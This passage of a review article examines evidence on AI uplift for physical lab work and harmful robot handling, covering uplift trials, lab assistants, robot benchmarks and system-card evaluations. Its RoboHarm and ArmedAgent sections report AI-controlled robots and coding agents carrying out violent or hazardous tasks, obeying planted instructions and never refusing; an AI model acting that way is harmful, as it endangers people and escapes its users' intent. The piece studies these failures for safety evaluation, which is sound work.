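| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

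In each of the last two rows, the groups differ by one person. Three of the five people in the internet group finished, so even if all five in the AI group had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the numbers in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift and say that measuring it would take more people.

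The researchers think their observations of how people used the AI were as valuable as the scores, and they still expect vision and voice to be essential in a future laboratory assistant. The failure they saw is evidence about only one early product, but it illustrates a problem that a better voice would not solve, because useful advice has to match the machine in front of the user. Companies have built newer camera-based assistants for this purpose.

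### Much larger gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI and the research group SecureBio, found that AI helped beginners far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 beginners questions and problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program and typically did one longer problem each, either with or without AI.

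On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

In Zhang and colleagues' adjusted figures, accuracy rose from roughly 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. Their paper gives the overall result as 4.16 times the accuracy, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this figure when it contrasts computer-based work with laboratory work, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a 5% chance has odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or a probability of about 18%.

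The laboratory trial's result was still very different. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16 there, about 17 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, among others. Safeguards probably don't explain it either, because the laboratory trial ran without classifiers, and about 90% of the people with AI in the computer study gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

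AI failed to help on only one set of tasks, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone who attempted these tasks received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, which had been in finding the right source. That explanation is uncertain because mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the results. But it fits the general point about baselines, that AI adds less when people already have good material.

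### Poor hands or poor advice?

The gap between the two studies has at least two possible explanations. Hands-on skill may be a barrier that written advice does little to lower, or the laboratory trial may have failed to show an effect that better models, better users or a larger sample would have revealed.

If the first explanation is right, people with a sound plan will still fail, and many did. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded and 17 did not get the result in the time they had.

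The same numbers support the second explanation even more directly. The original count of 12 successes out of 56 suggested a 21% success rate at the bench. Among the people whose plan could have worked, the rate was 41%. Bad plans accounted for much of what looked like poor technique, and the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. But the reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether people without AI planned any better.

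The laboratory trial also gave some support to critics of the tacit knowledge argument. Hong and colleagues had expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. Whatever stopped most people from finishing, beginners with time, materials and online resources could learn at least one skill that had seemed tacit.

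Beginners failed to get much of the information the models could provide, even on tasks that involved no physical work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often beat beginners using AI. On one test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49% and beginners with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Participants had received four hours of training in using AI, and METR suggests that many people may be slow to learn how to get the most from it.

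However, on the one task where Hong and colleagues could analyse this, people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not measurably more successful. This counts against the idea that beginners would have done well if they had used AI more. Skilled use could still help, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the existing studies don't show how much of the gap each accounts for. Unlike the laboratory trial, the computer study involved no physical work, but it also posed precise questions, lasted hours instead of weeks, and didn't require people to complete a chain of tasks. A third group in the laboratory, working from correct instructions written by an expert, would help to separate the causes. If most of that group failed, the barrier would be carrying out the work, whereas if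 most succeeded, the AI group's problem would have been the advice or how people used it.

### What newer models might change

No trial of beginners doing laboratory work with 2026 models appears to be public yet. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better. That removes two obstacles beginners faced in 2025. But the reanalysis examined only the advice, and nobody has shown what the same beginners would have achieved with better answers.

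Tests of newer models working alone have had mixed results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what each laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Newer models may therefore help experts more than beginners, who usually couldn't supply such a hint. METR says researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, and that these will be considerably harder to run.

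OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. This test too involves no human user and no physical work. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that working scientists use AI heavily but benefit from it less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

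Forecasters who have seen the 2025 results expect slow progress. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They add that AI's scores on written benchmarks have been outpacing most forecasts. In a repeat with 77 people in the AI group, 7% would mean five or six people finishing instead of the original four, a difference too small to show whether the newer models had helped.

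## Can robots or camera-based assistants do laboratory work?

The beginners in the laboratory trial had to notice a problem and describe it before an AI model could help. A camera-based assistant might detect the problem without being asked, and a robot could do the handling itself. Researchers have built both for ordinary laboratory work. Most of these systems use vision-language models (VLMs) instead of models trained to predict video, so their results show what physical help AI can give but rarely show how much video prediction adds.

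### Watching someone work

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that send short clips of the wearer's work to a vision-language model. The model compares each clip with the written procedure, and the glasses display the next step or a warning.

To see how well general models could do this, the researchers collected more than 200 videos that seven scientists had recorded while working. Experts marked the mistakes in the videos, then scored four models' answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at writing out what the scientist had done, scoring 2.86. The leading models scored only about 2 at finding mistakes.

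*ExpVid* (2025), a benchmark of experiment videos from 13 disciplines, explains why such footage is difficult. Tools are small and often hidden, important actions can be barely visible, and an early step may affect a much later result. In *SciVideoBench* (2025), which asks research-level questions about experiment videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the best of 21 models but still struggled. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may make fewer mistakes.

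Further training on laboratory videos helped a great deal. Cong and colleagues trained a VLM on such videos with written annotations, and its largest version detected errors with over 90% accuracy on videos left out of training. Those test videos came from the same collections as the training videos, so accuracy in an unfamiliar laboratory could be lower. The model learned from video by connecting footage with text and receiving rewards for good answers, rather than by predicting what comes next.

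Even high accuracy can produce a poor assistant, because most moments of laboratory work contain no mistake. Suppose an assistant checks a clip every ten seconds, catches 96% of mistakes and wrongly flags 4% of correct clips. In an hour it makes 360 checks. If one clip contains a mistake, the share of alarms that are real is about

$$\frac{0.96 \times 1}{0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 359} \approx 0.06$$

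The user would get about 15 alarms an hour, nearly all of them false. An assistant can reduce this number by considering earlier clips before it raises an alarm.

### Do the people wearing the glasses do better?

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, built such a memory into APEX, a system for people making tiny electronic devices in a Harvard cleanroom. The user wears mixed-reality goggles, and several copies of Google's Gemini models keep a running record of what the user has done. In tests that staged four mistakes five times each, APEX recognised them with an average accuracy of 96%. A model given only the list of steps and the current picture scored 26 to 60 percentage points lower, depending on the mistake, so much of the accuracy came from the software around the model.

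Lin and colleagues also tested whether APEX's advice helped novices. In one fabrication procedure, novices with APEX did about as well as experienced users, while novices with only the equipment manual often failed to finish. In a second procedure, the novices with APEX produced a film of the right thickness on their first attempt. The others either couldn't make a continuous film or missed the target thickness by a wide margin.

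This is the most direct evidence that a camera-based assistant improves people's results, but the study compared very few people. Its baseline was also weak, since it was a manual and a beginner could normally use the internet, tutorial videos and a chatbot. APEX's guidance drew on recordings of experts doing the same procedures, so some of the benefit may have come from those recordings instead of the live monitoring.

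The evidence for LabOS is weaker. Cong and colleagues report that junior scientists who trained with the glasses carried out a demanding cell experiment with over 80% efficiency. According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, the junior scientists had trained for a week, and Cong, who co-leads the project, couldn't tell their results from experts' results. But there was no comparison group of similar juniors working without the glasses, so nobody can tell how much the glasses contributed. Kourosh Darvish, a robotics researcher at the University of Toronto who was not involved, told the magazine that the field needs common standards for validating such systems.

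Both systems seem far better suited to their surroundings than the early assistant at Los Alamos that told people to press red buttons that didn't exist. But experts had prepared both systems by supplying written procedures and recording their own work. A person working alone on an unfamiliar task wouldn't have that preparation, so these results probably overstate how much the systems would help such a person.

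### Could a video generator demonstrate the next step?

A video generator could in principle show users what to do next in a picture of their own workspace. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LabInstruct*, tested eight generators on 204 ordinary laboratory tasks. Each generator received a picture of the workspace and a written instruction, and an AI judge checked the resulting video against a list of requirements. The score for each video is a product:

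$$\text{score} = \text{quality} \times \text{completion} \times \text{scene} \times \text{safety}$$

Quality combines object consistency, the correctness of actions and their results, and physical plausibility. Completion is 1 if the video meets every critical requirement, 0.5 if it misses one and 0 if it misses two or more. Of the last two factors, one is 0 if the workspace changes inexplicably and the other is 0 if the video shows something unsafe. Otherwise, each is 1.

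MiniMax-H3 did best, with an average of 46.3 out of 100, while Cosmos3-Super scored 22.8. On multi-step tasks, Cosmos3-Super scored 90.8 for keeping objects consistent but only 37.1 for showing the right actions. Its videos can therefore look convincing but show the wrong procedure, which a beginner would struggle to notice. A recording of a real person doing the task is probably a safer guide.

A demonstration should also change when the conditions change. *SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten video generators on 222 pairs of simple experiments that differ in one condition. For example, an orange floats in water with its peel on and sinks without it, but the best generator, Seedance 2.5, showed it floating both times. Seedance 2.5 showed the right outcome in 53.8% of its videos but got both videos in a pair right only 24.8% of the time.

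Cosmos3-Super can answer in text as well as generate video. In text, it predicted both outcomes correctly for 63.1% of pairs. In video, it got both right for 9.0%, and stating the correct outcome in the request raised this only to 27.5%. The model clearly has some relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in its videos, though the text result doesn't show whether it came from video or from writing. Either way, the written answer is the better guide, as it was in FlipTest.

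### Why clear glass is hard to see

Camera-based assistants and robots both have to locate containers, many of which are transparent. Unlike an opaque cup, which has its own colour and texture, a clear tube mostly shows whatever is behind it, distorted by the glass and liquid, along with bright reflections that move when the camera or lamp moves.

The edges are faint because clear materials reflect little light. When light passes straight from one clear material into another, the share that reflects is

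$$R = \left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which describe how much each slows light. Air has an index of about 1.0, water 1.33 and ordinary glass 1.5. A boundary between air and glass reflects 4% of the light, compared with only about 0.4% for a boundary between water and glass. A camera therefore has very little to detect where clear liquid touches the inside of a container.

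Depth sensors don't easily solve this problem. They usually rely on light reflecting off a surface or on matching the same detail in two pictures, and transparent objects interfere with both. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), which introduces a laboratory robot, notes that estimates of depth and of objects' outlines can become unstable as a result.

Overexposing the robot's camera also lowered its success at placing one kind of tube in a rack, from 40% to 32%. Training on artificially brightened and darkened pictures raised success under the same bad lighting to 72%. On a job with several steps, however, the same training raised the share of steps completed only from 40% to 44%, so the robot was still unreliable.

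### Recognising hazards

A model can also see a container and fail to recognise that it is dangerous. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks using pictures from a robot's cameras. Each model had to identify hazards, explain the risk and plan a safe response. At the highest of four risk levels, the correct response was to refuse the task.

| | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended safety score | Serious risks rated too low |
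|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest open-ended score of any model, but people scored over 30 points higher. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet got the same share of multiple-choice questions right, yet their open-ended scores differed by almost 10 points. A multiple-choice test is therefore a poor way to predict whether a model will notice a hazard when it has no list of answers to choose from.

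GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors that human annotators had listed, but only 42% of the factors it named were on their list. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the models' general difficulty to clear glassware. Maps of how much each part of a picture influenced the models showed that opaque, high-contrast objects had the most influence, and sharper pictures improved recognition.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* also found weak hazard recognition, with none of the models it tested exceeding 70% accuracy. These scores don't measure whether a model can help someone handle objects. A model that misses hazards is a worse assistant for any purpose, because it could lead a beginner into an accident. It also can't be relied on to refuse a dangerous task based on what its camera shows.

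### Who did the work in OpenAI's experiment?

Laboratories used robots long before video models were trained to control them. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes automated platforms that have made new materials and mobile robots that carry samples between stations. Conventional automation works well when engineers can fix the layout and program the movements in advance. A learned controller is worth using only if it works better than conventional automation when objects, positions or instructions vary.

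Reports of AI speeding up laboratory research also need careful reading, because the AI may have contributed ideas while people did the physical work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test on a routine procedure in a harmless system. GPT-5 proposed changes, human scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used those results to propose more changes. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

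The scientists did all the physical work behind that figure. They measured each candidate once in early screening, and many of the best ones had smaller effects when retested, but the final result held up in three independent experiments. The study is good evidence that GPT-5 could improve a procedure for people who already knew how to perform it, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could teach the procedure to a beginner.

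Separately, a robot ran the standard procedure and an improved version from the first round of proposals. The improved version did 2.13 times as well as the standard one when the robot performed it and 2.39 times as well when people did. The robot's absolute yields were about ten times lower than people's, but the ratios don't show this because the loss affected both versions. For instance, if the improvement took a scientist from 100 successes to 239, it would have taken the robot from about 10 to 21.

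The robot combined a language model that translated instructions into actions, a vision system that located objects, and software that planned the arm's path. OpenAI doesn't mention using video prediction. So the experiment is an example of a fairly flexible laboratory robot working without a video model, though much less effectively than a person.

### A robot with learned movements

BioProVLA-Agent controls its robot with a small vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on 100 demonstrations of each of 15 ordinary tasks, such as closing a lid or putting a tube in a rack. Another model uses pictures of the scene to check whether the robot can start a task and whether it has finished.

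| Test | Result | Size of test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks with one arm | 47% to 100% success, average 64% | Three rounds per task |
| 3 tasks with two arms | 33% to 55% success, average 42% | Three rounds per task |
| 6 jobs of two or three steps | 55% to 75% of steps completed | 20 trials per job |
| Checking the state of the scene | 83% correct | 75 cases |

The percentages for single tasks are consistent with 20 trials in each round, or 60 per task. For a task with a true success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The robot closed one lid every time, but it completed most other tasks much less reliably, even though it had seen all of them demonstrated.

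The results for longer jobs count completed steps, not completed jobs. In one three-step job, the robot completed 57% of the steps, which is 34 out of 60. It could have finished the whole job in 11 of the 20 trials, or in none of them if it always missed at least one step. Its success rates on the three steps separately were about 57%, 48% and 100%. If success on one step didn't affect the others, it would finish the job with probability

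$$0.57 \times 0.48 \times 1.00 \approx 0.27$$

The checking model has a similar problem. With reference examples, it was right in 62 of 75 cases, up from 55 without them. A three-step job needs six checks, one before and one after each step. If each check were 83% accurate and errors were independent, all six would be right only about a third of the time. Some errors would cause an unnecessary retry or request for help, but others would let the robot continue after a failed step.

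This robot did not use video prediction to control its movements. The researchers compared its controller, SmolVLA, with two others but did not test the effect of video pretraining. Better training pictures raised the robot's average success on the one-armed tasks by only about 5 percentage points. To find out whether video pretraining would help more, researchers would have to train the same laboratory robot with and without it, as ZimaBlue's developers did for household tasks.

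A robot that often fails needs to detect its failures. *LabRobFail* (2026) tested general models on recordings of robots in a chemistry laboratory. Four small open vision-language models were right 47% to 60% of the time about whether a failure had occurred, but only 6% to 14% of the time about when it happened. A robot needs to identify when something went wrong to decide which steps to repeat. Larger models would probably do better.

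Real laboratories also vary in ways that benchmarks leave out. *LabVLA* (2026) tests another VLA on LabUtopia, a benchmark of laboratory tasks. Its developers warn that equipment drifts, materials vary and samples can become contaminated, and they say a substantial gap remains before people could trust a robot with a real experiment. They expect robots to start by assisting with routine parts of experiments under human supervision.

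## What is publicly known about weapons assembly and other harmful handling?

Researchers have published success rates for laboratory robots, but none of the studies described so far measured whether a video model or a robot controller makes anyone better at assembling a weapon. RoboHarm and ArmedAgent, the two tests of harmful robot behaviour that come closest, don't measure this either. *Embodied AI*, a policy review (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), lists deliberate physical harm among the risks of AI systems with bodies and calls these risks "critically understudied".

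The lack of published results doesn't show that the risk is low. A government or company that ran such a test would have good reason to keep the result secret, particularly if it was alarming. The public record could therefore look much the same whether tests had produced worrying results, produced reassuring ones or never been run.

Perlo and colleagues note that developers have already designed AI-controlled drones for lethal use, but a drone's ability to attack someone is not evidence that a robot could assemble a weapon.

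### Why written information was not enough

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known historical argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They studied how nuclear weapons had spread, interviewed American designers, and concluded that developing these weapons depends on people's unwritten knowledge as well as on documents and equations. If all the designers retired without training successors, a later programme would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

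Britain took nearly six years to go from deciding to build a bomb to its first test in 1952, even though British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, which produced a bomb in about three years. But Britain also had much less money and industry to spare, so we can't tell from the delay how much of the difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The programmes she studied rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, regardless of their budgets. She argues that teams hold much of the necessary knowledge, so its value depends on how well an organisation lets staff learn from one another.

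Much of the knowledge in both accounts is judgement rather than dexterity. A film of someone's hands doesn't record why they chose one course over another, so even a robot that had learned every movement from film might lack much of what these programmes struggled to pass on.

### Does the argument extend to AI?

The historical cases mostly compare people who had documents with people who had experienced colleagues. An AI model differs from both, but it can answer follow-up questions, and a camera-based assistant can look at the user's work. If Brent and McKelvey are right that a model can put useful advice about each tacit ability into words, AI is more like a colleague than a document.

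*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a worst case in which AI systems rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, especially by condensing tacit knowledge. This is a possibility rather than a measured result. The paper also simulates a "Limited AI" case in which progress levels off.

Another objection is that a robot's skill can be copied. Each student has to learn a skill afresh, and an expert's skill can die with the expert, but a trained robot controller is a file that a second robot of the same kind can run without learning anything. If a robot acquired a skill that people find hard to teach, that skill could therefore spread in a way that a designer's judgement can't. This seems right in principle, but the robot would first have to acquire the skill, and controllers often need further training before they work on a different machine.

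The historical cases are also few, and nobody ran the same programme with and without experienced staff, so they can't show how large the tacit barrier was, let alone how much of it AI would remove. The 2025 laboratory trial tested AI advice more directly and found no measurable improvement in how many beginners completed the central tasks. The history gives good reason to doubt that more written information would be enough, but less reason to doubt that a system that can practise, watch and respond would be.

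### Willingness and competence in RoboHarm

Public tests of harmful robot behaviour measure whether a robot under AI control attempts a harmful act, and sometimes whether it succeeds, which is a narrower subject than weapons work. In September 2026, the evaluation group Robocurve released RoboHarm, a benchmark of five tasks for a two-armed robot that uses the group's open-source testing framework, Inspect Robots. One task involves violence against a baby doll. The other four sound like ordinary chores but would create a danger such as fire, explosion, electric shock or toxic fumes.

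Robocurve first tested three controllers, with 20 trials of each task. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, gives the results:

| Controller | Safety refusals in 100 trials | Completed in 100 trials | Completed when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 | 43% |
| MolmoAct2, a VLA | 0 | 6 | 6% |

Across all 300 trials, the controllers refused for safety reasons 7% of the time and completed the harmful task a third of the time. The last column separates competence from willingness, because

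$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{attempted})$$

For Astra this is 0.97 × 0.62 ≈ 0.60. (It also declined once for a reason unrelated to safety.) MolmoAct2 never refused, but it was far less capable. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (爱范儿, 2026) explains that this kind of controller has no mechanism for refusing. MolmoAct2's low completion rate therefore doesn't indicate caution, and a more capable version that still couldn't refuse would complete more of the tasks.

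Claude Fable 5.1's overall refusal rate was 20% because it refused the doll task in all 20 trials and never refused any of the other four tasks. It reliably recognised one kind of harm rather than being slightly cautious about everything.

These figures describe what the robots did but don't measure how much danger they created. Popular AI notes that the surviving documentation doesn't fully show whether every appliance had power or what every container held. Each task also had only one wording. 爱范儿 reports the objection that a household robot should be allowed to do things to a plastic doll that it must not do to a person, and that a robot too cautious to touch the doll might be unable to cook.

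### Why a model that refuses in text may act

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) extended RoboHarm to seven general models to test whether refusals in conversation carry over to controlling robots. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions. In a simulation of the same scenes, they refused 25% of the time when writing a program for the robot and about 19% when directing its gripper or joints.

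On the real robot, models refused 18% of 612 trials when they directed the gripper and 41% of 252 trials when they directed the joints. Overall, they refused about a quarter of the 864 trials. Joint control may not have caused the whole difference, because two of the six models tested with gripper control refused none of their 201 trials and were not tested with joint control. Without those two, the refusal rate for gripper control would be about 27%.

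Sun and colleagues tested whether the models rarely refused because they couldn't tell what the objects were. They gave the models controlling a simulated gripper a written list of the objects, but the models still refused only 18% of the time. When asked in text to plan for a robot, models with the same list refused most requests for three of the hidden hazards, but they never refused those tasks when they controlled the arm.

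Transcripts from the real robot show several kinds of failure, and only some of them show a willingness to do harm. Most often, the model misidentified an object. In other trials, it named the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen. In a few, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll as a doll and went ahead anyway, although it had refused the same task every time in text. Even refusals didn't always reflect a judgement about harm. Of the 69 refusals of the doll task before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant.

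Claude Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern. It gave written instructions for the doll task in all ten text trials but refused the act every time in Robocurve's first set of real-robot trials. A model's willingness to act can therefore be higher or lower than a text test suggests, although overall the models refused far more often in text.

Other studies suggest that the problem isn't specific to RoboHarm. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when they answered in text, but much less safely when they controlled a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. An earlier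 study, described in King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, found that every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. That study measured whether models approved commands, which requires no physical skill.

### Coding agents that control a robot

In RoboHarm, the model works inside software made for controlling a robot. A coding agent that controls a robot arm can also write and run programs, open files, and read email or web pages. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) introduced ArmedAgent, a benchmark that tests such agents on 36 tasks in five scenarios, including an office and a laboratory. The tasks cover four kinds of harm: physical injury and hazards, property damage or waste, interference with the computer system, and prohibited images or text.

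The danger in these tasks comes from three sources. In some tasks, the user makes an innocent request without noticing a hazard. In others, the user wants to cause harm. In the rest, a third party has planted instructions in something the agent reads while working.

Sun and Zhang tested GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, along with two related OpenAI models. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode. Overall, between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe outcome, and in the rest the agent tried but failed. For malicious requests alone, the range was 50% to 100%.

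Judging by the reported percentages, only eight of the 36 tasks involved a malicious user, while 17 began with an innocent request and 11 involved planted instructions. The overall figures therefore don't measure obedience to malicious users. The researchers also counted a harmful change to the robot's settings as a success even if the arm never moved, so some unsafe outcomes required no handling of objects.

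No model refused, so the scores differ only because of how often the agents reached the unsafe outcome. Astra's overall rate rose from 72% (26 of 36) at low reasoning effort to 94% (33 of 35) at high effort. Its rate on malicious requests rose from 50% to 100%, but this appears to be a change from four of eight to seven of seven. The overall rise covers more cases, so it is better evidence that extra reasoning helped the agent finish tasks it had started.

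The researchers also ran five tasks on a real robot arm, once each, and Astra completed all five. Two involved damaging an electronic part, and three involved offensive drawings or writing. These trials show that such failures can happen outside a simulation, but five selected successes can't show how often they happen.

None of the tasks Sun and Zhang describe involves assembling a weapon. They argue that coding agents can carry out harmful tasks that earlier robot controllers, including world-action models, could not, but they tested only general models. Neither ArmedAgent nor RoboHarm compared controllers with and without video pretraining, so they provide no evidence about what video models add.

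### From simple acts to skilled assembly

An act that does great harm, such as pushing a heavy object off a balcony, can take less skill than a harmless one. StationeryBench, another test in the 爱范儿 article, covers ordinary desk work, much of which needs two arms. GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 7 of its 100 trials, although it completed 60 of 100 in RoboHarm. In 20 attempts, it never managed to open a box, take out an eraser and close the lid again.

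RoboHarm's completion rate is therefore a poor guide to skilled assembly. The StationeryBench result isn't a lasting limit either, because GPT-6.2 Astra already does better than its predecessor at ordinary tasks.

Success at ordinary assembly would still be weak evidence about a hazardous task. One reason is that benchmarks usually forgive mistakes. Suppose a robot succeeds on 30% of its attempts and can try ten times. If failures do no damage and the attempts are independent, its chance of eventually succeeding is

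$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

The chance would be only about 46% if half of its failures ended the work for good, and 30% if all of them did. The same skill can therefore produce very different results, depending on how often a failure ends the work. GPT-6 Astra's best RoboDojo score relied on many retries in simulation, but on a real robot, retries can cause damage even during ordinary work. 爱范儿 reports that one research team ended its real-robot tests early after Astra made unsafe movements and damaged the hardware.

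Materials are another difference. None of the robot tests described earlier deliberately changed an object's weight or friction without changing its appearance, so good results don't show that a robot would handle a material missing from its training.

A robot's test score also doesn't measure access to equipment and materials. Researchers choose a suitable robot, supply every object and arrange the workspace before a trial begins. A person attempting hazardous work would have to obtain the robot and materials and set up the workspace, and the robot's manual skill would not help with that.

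These differences mostly make success on ordinary tasks look more worrying than it should, but failure on them isn't strong reassurance. A general benchmark may understate what a system can do after training on one job, as the swinging-lamp study found for video prediction. Well-resourced groups may also have equipment and experienced staff that public tests lack.

Harmful handling is also hard to restrict without restricting harmless handling, because the two are similar. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025), vision-language models controlled robots that had to apply force to human body parts, which can help or hurt a person. Safeguards reduced both the harmful and the helpful behaviour.

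## What do dangerous-capability evaluations test, and what do they miss?

Before releasing a powerful model, AI developers usually test whether it could help someone do great harm, then publish the results in a system card or model report. The most detailed tests concern chemical and biological weapons. These tests now include more than written questions, but they mostly measure what people and models can plan, predict or answer, not what anyone can do by hand.

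### Words, pictures and planning exercises

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The card describes the work involved as needing skill as well as knowledge, and reports these tests:

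| Test | What the model or person works with | What graders score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Written questions with images | Answers |
| Long virology tasks | Text and software tools | Written designs |
| Molecular biology tasks | Sequence data and code | Predictions and designs |
| Red teaming | Experts and non-experts questioning the model | Written scenarios |
| Tabletop exercise | Teams of biologists and AI specialists using the model | Written research plans |

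The card's chemical and biological section describes no test that uses video, a laboratory bench or a robot.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to testing practical skill. According to SecureBio, which helped develop it, its 322 questions cover tacit and visual knowledge as well as fundamentals. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, well above the experts' average. But a photograph of a failed experiment may not show what the person's hands did. OpenAI says that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results.

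Small differences on this test also mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order.

In the tabletop exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

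Five teams are too few to establish this. Even if the specialists had taken the top two places, chance would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two teams out of five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise doesn't measure what the model added. The only evidence of that is the participants' opinion, and seven of nine thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

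Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an older Anthropic trial that did include a comparison group. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. This design can measure uplift in planning, but nobody had to carry out a plan.

The newest exercise, for Mythos 5.2, is larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model can therefore save people a lot of planning time even when the plan probably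 wouldn't work. Such estimates also need checking against results, since forecasters expected far more benefit from AI than the 2025 laboratory trial found.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that this judgement relies on too few people. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero, so an average would not reflect any of their views. The review also criticises Anthropic for reporting no independent assessment of these risks.

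### A simulated laboratory and a short deadline

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates its tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities from others that it treats as informational. Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using a simulated laboratory and harmless stand-in organisms, according to the system card's account as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

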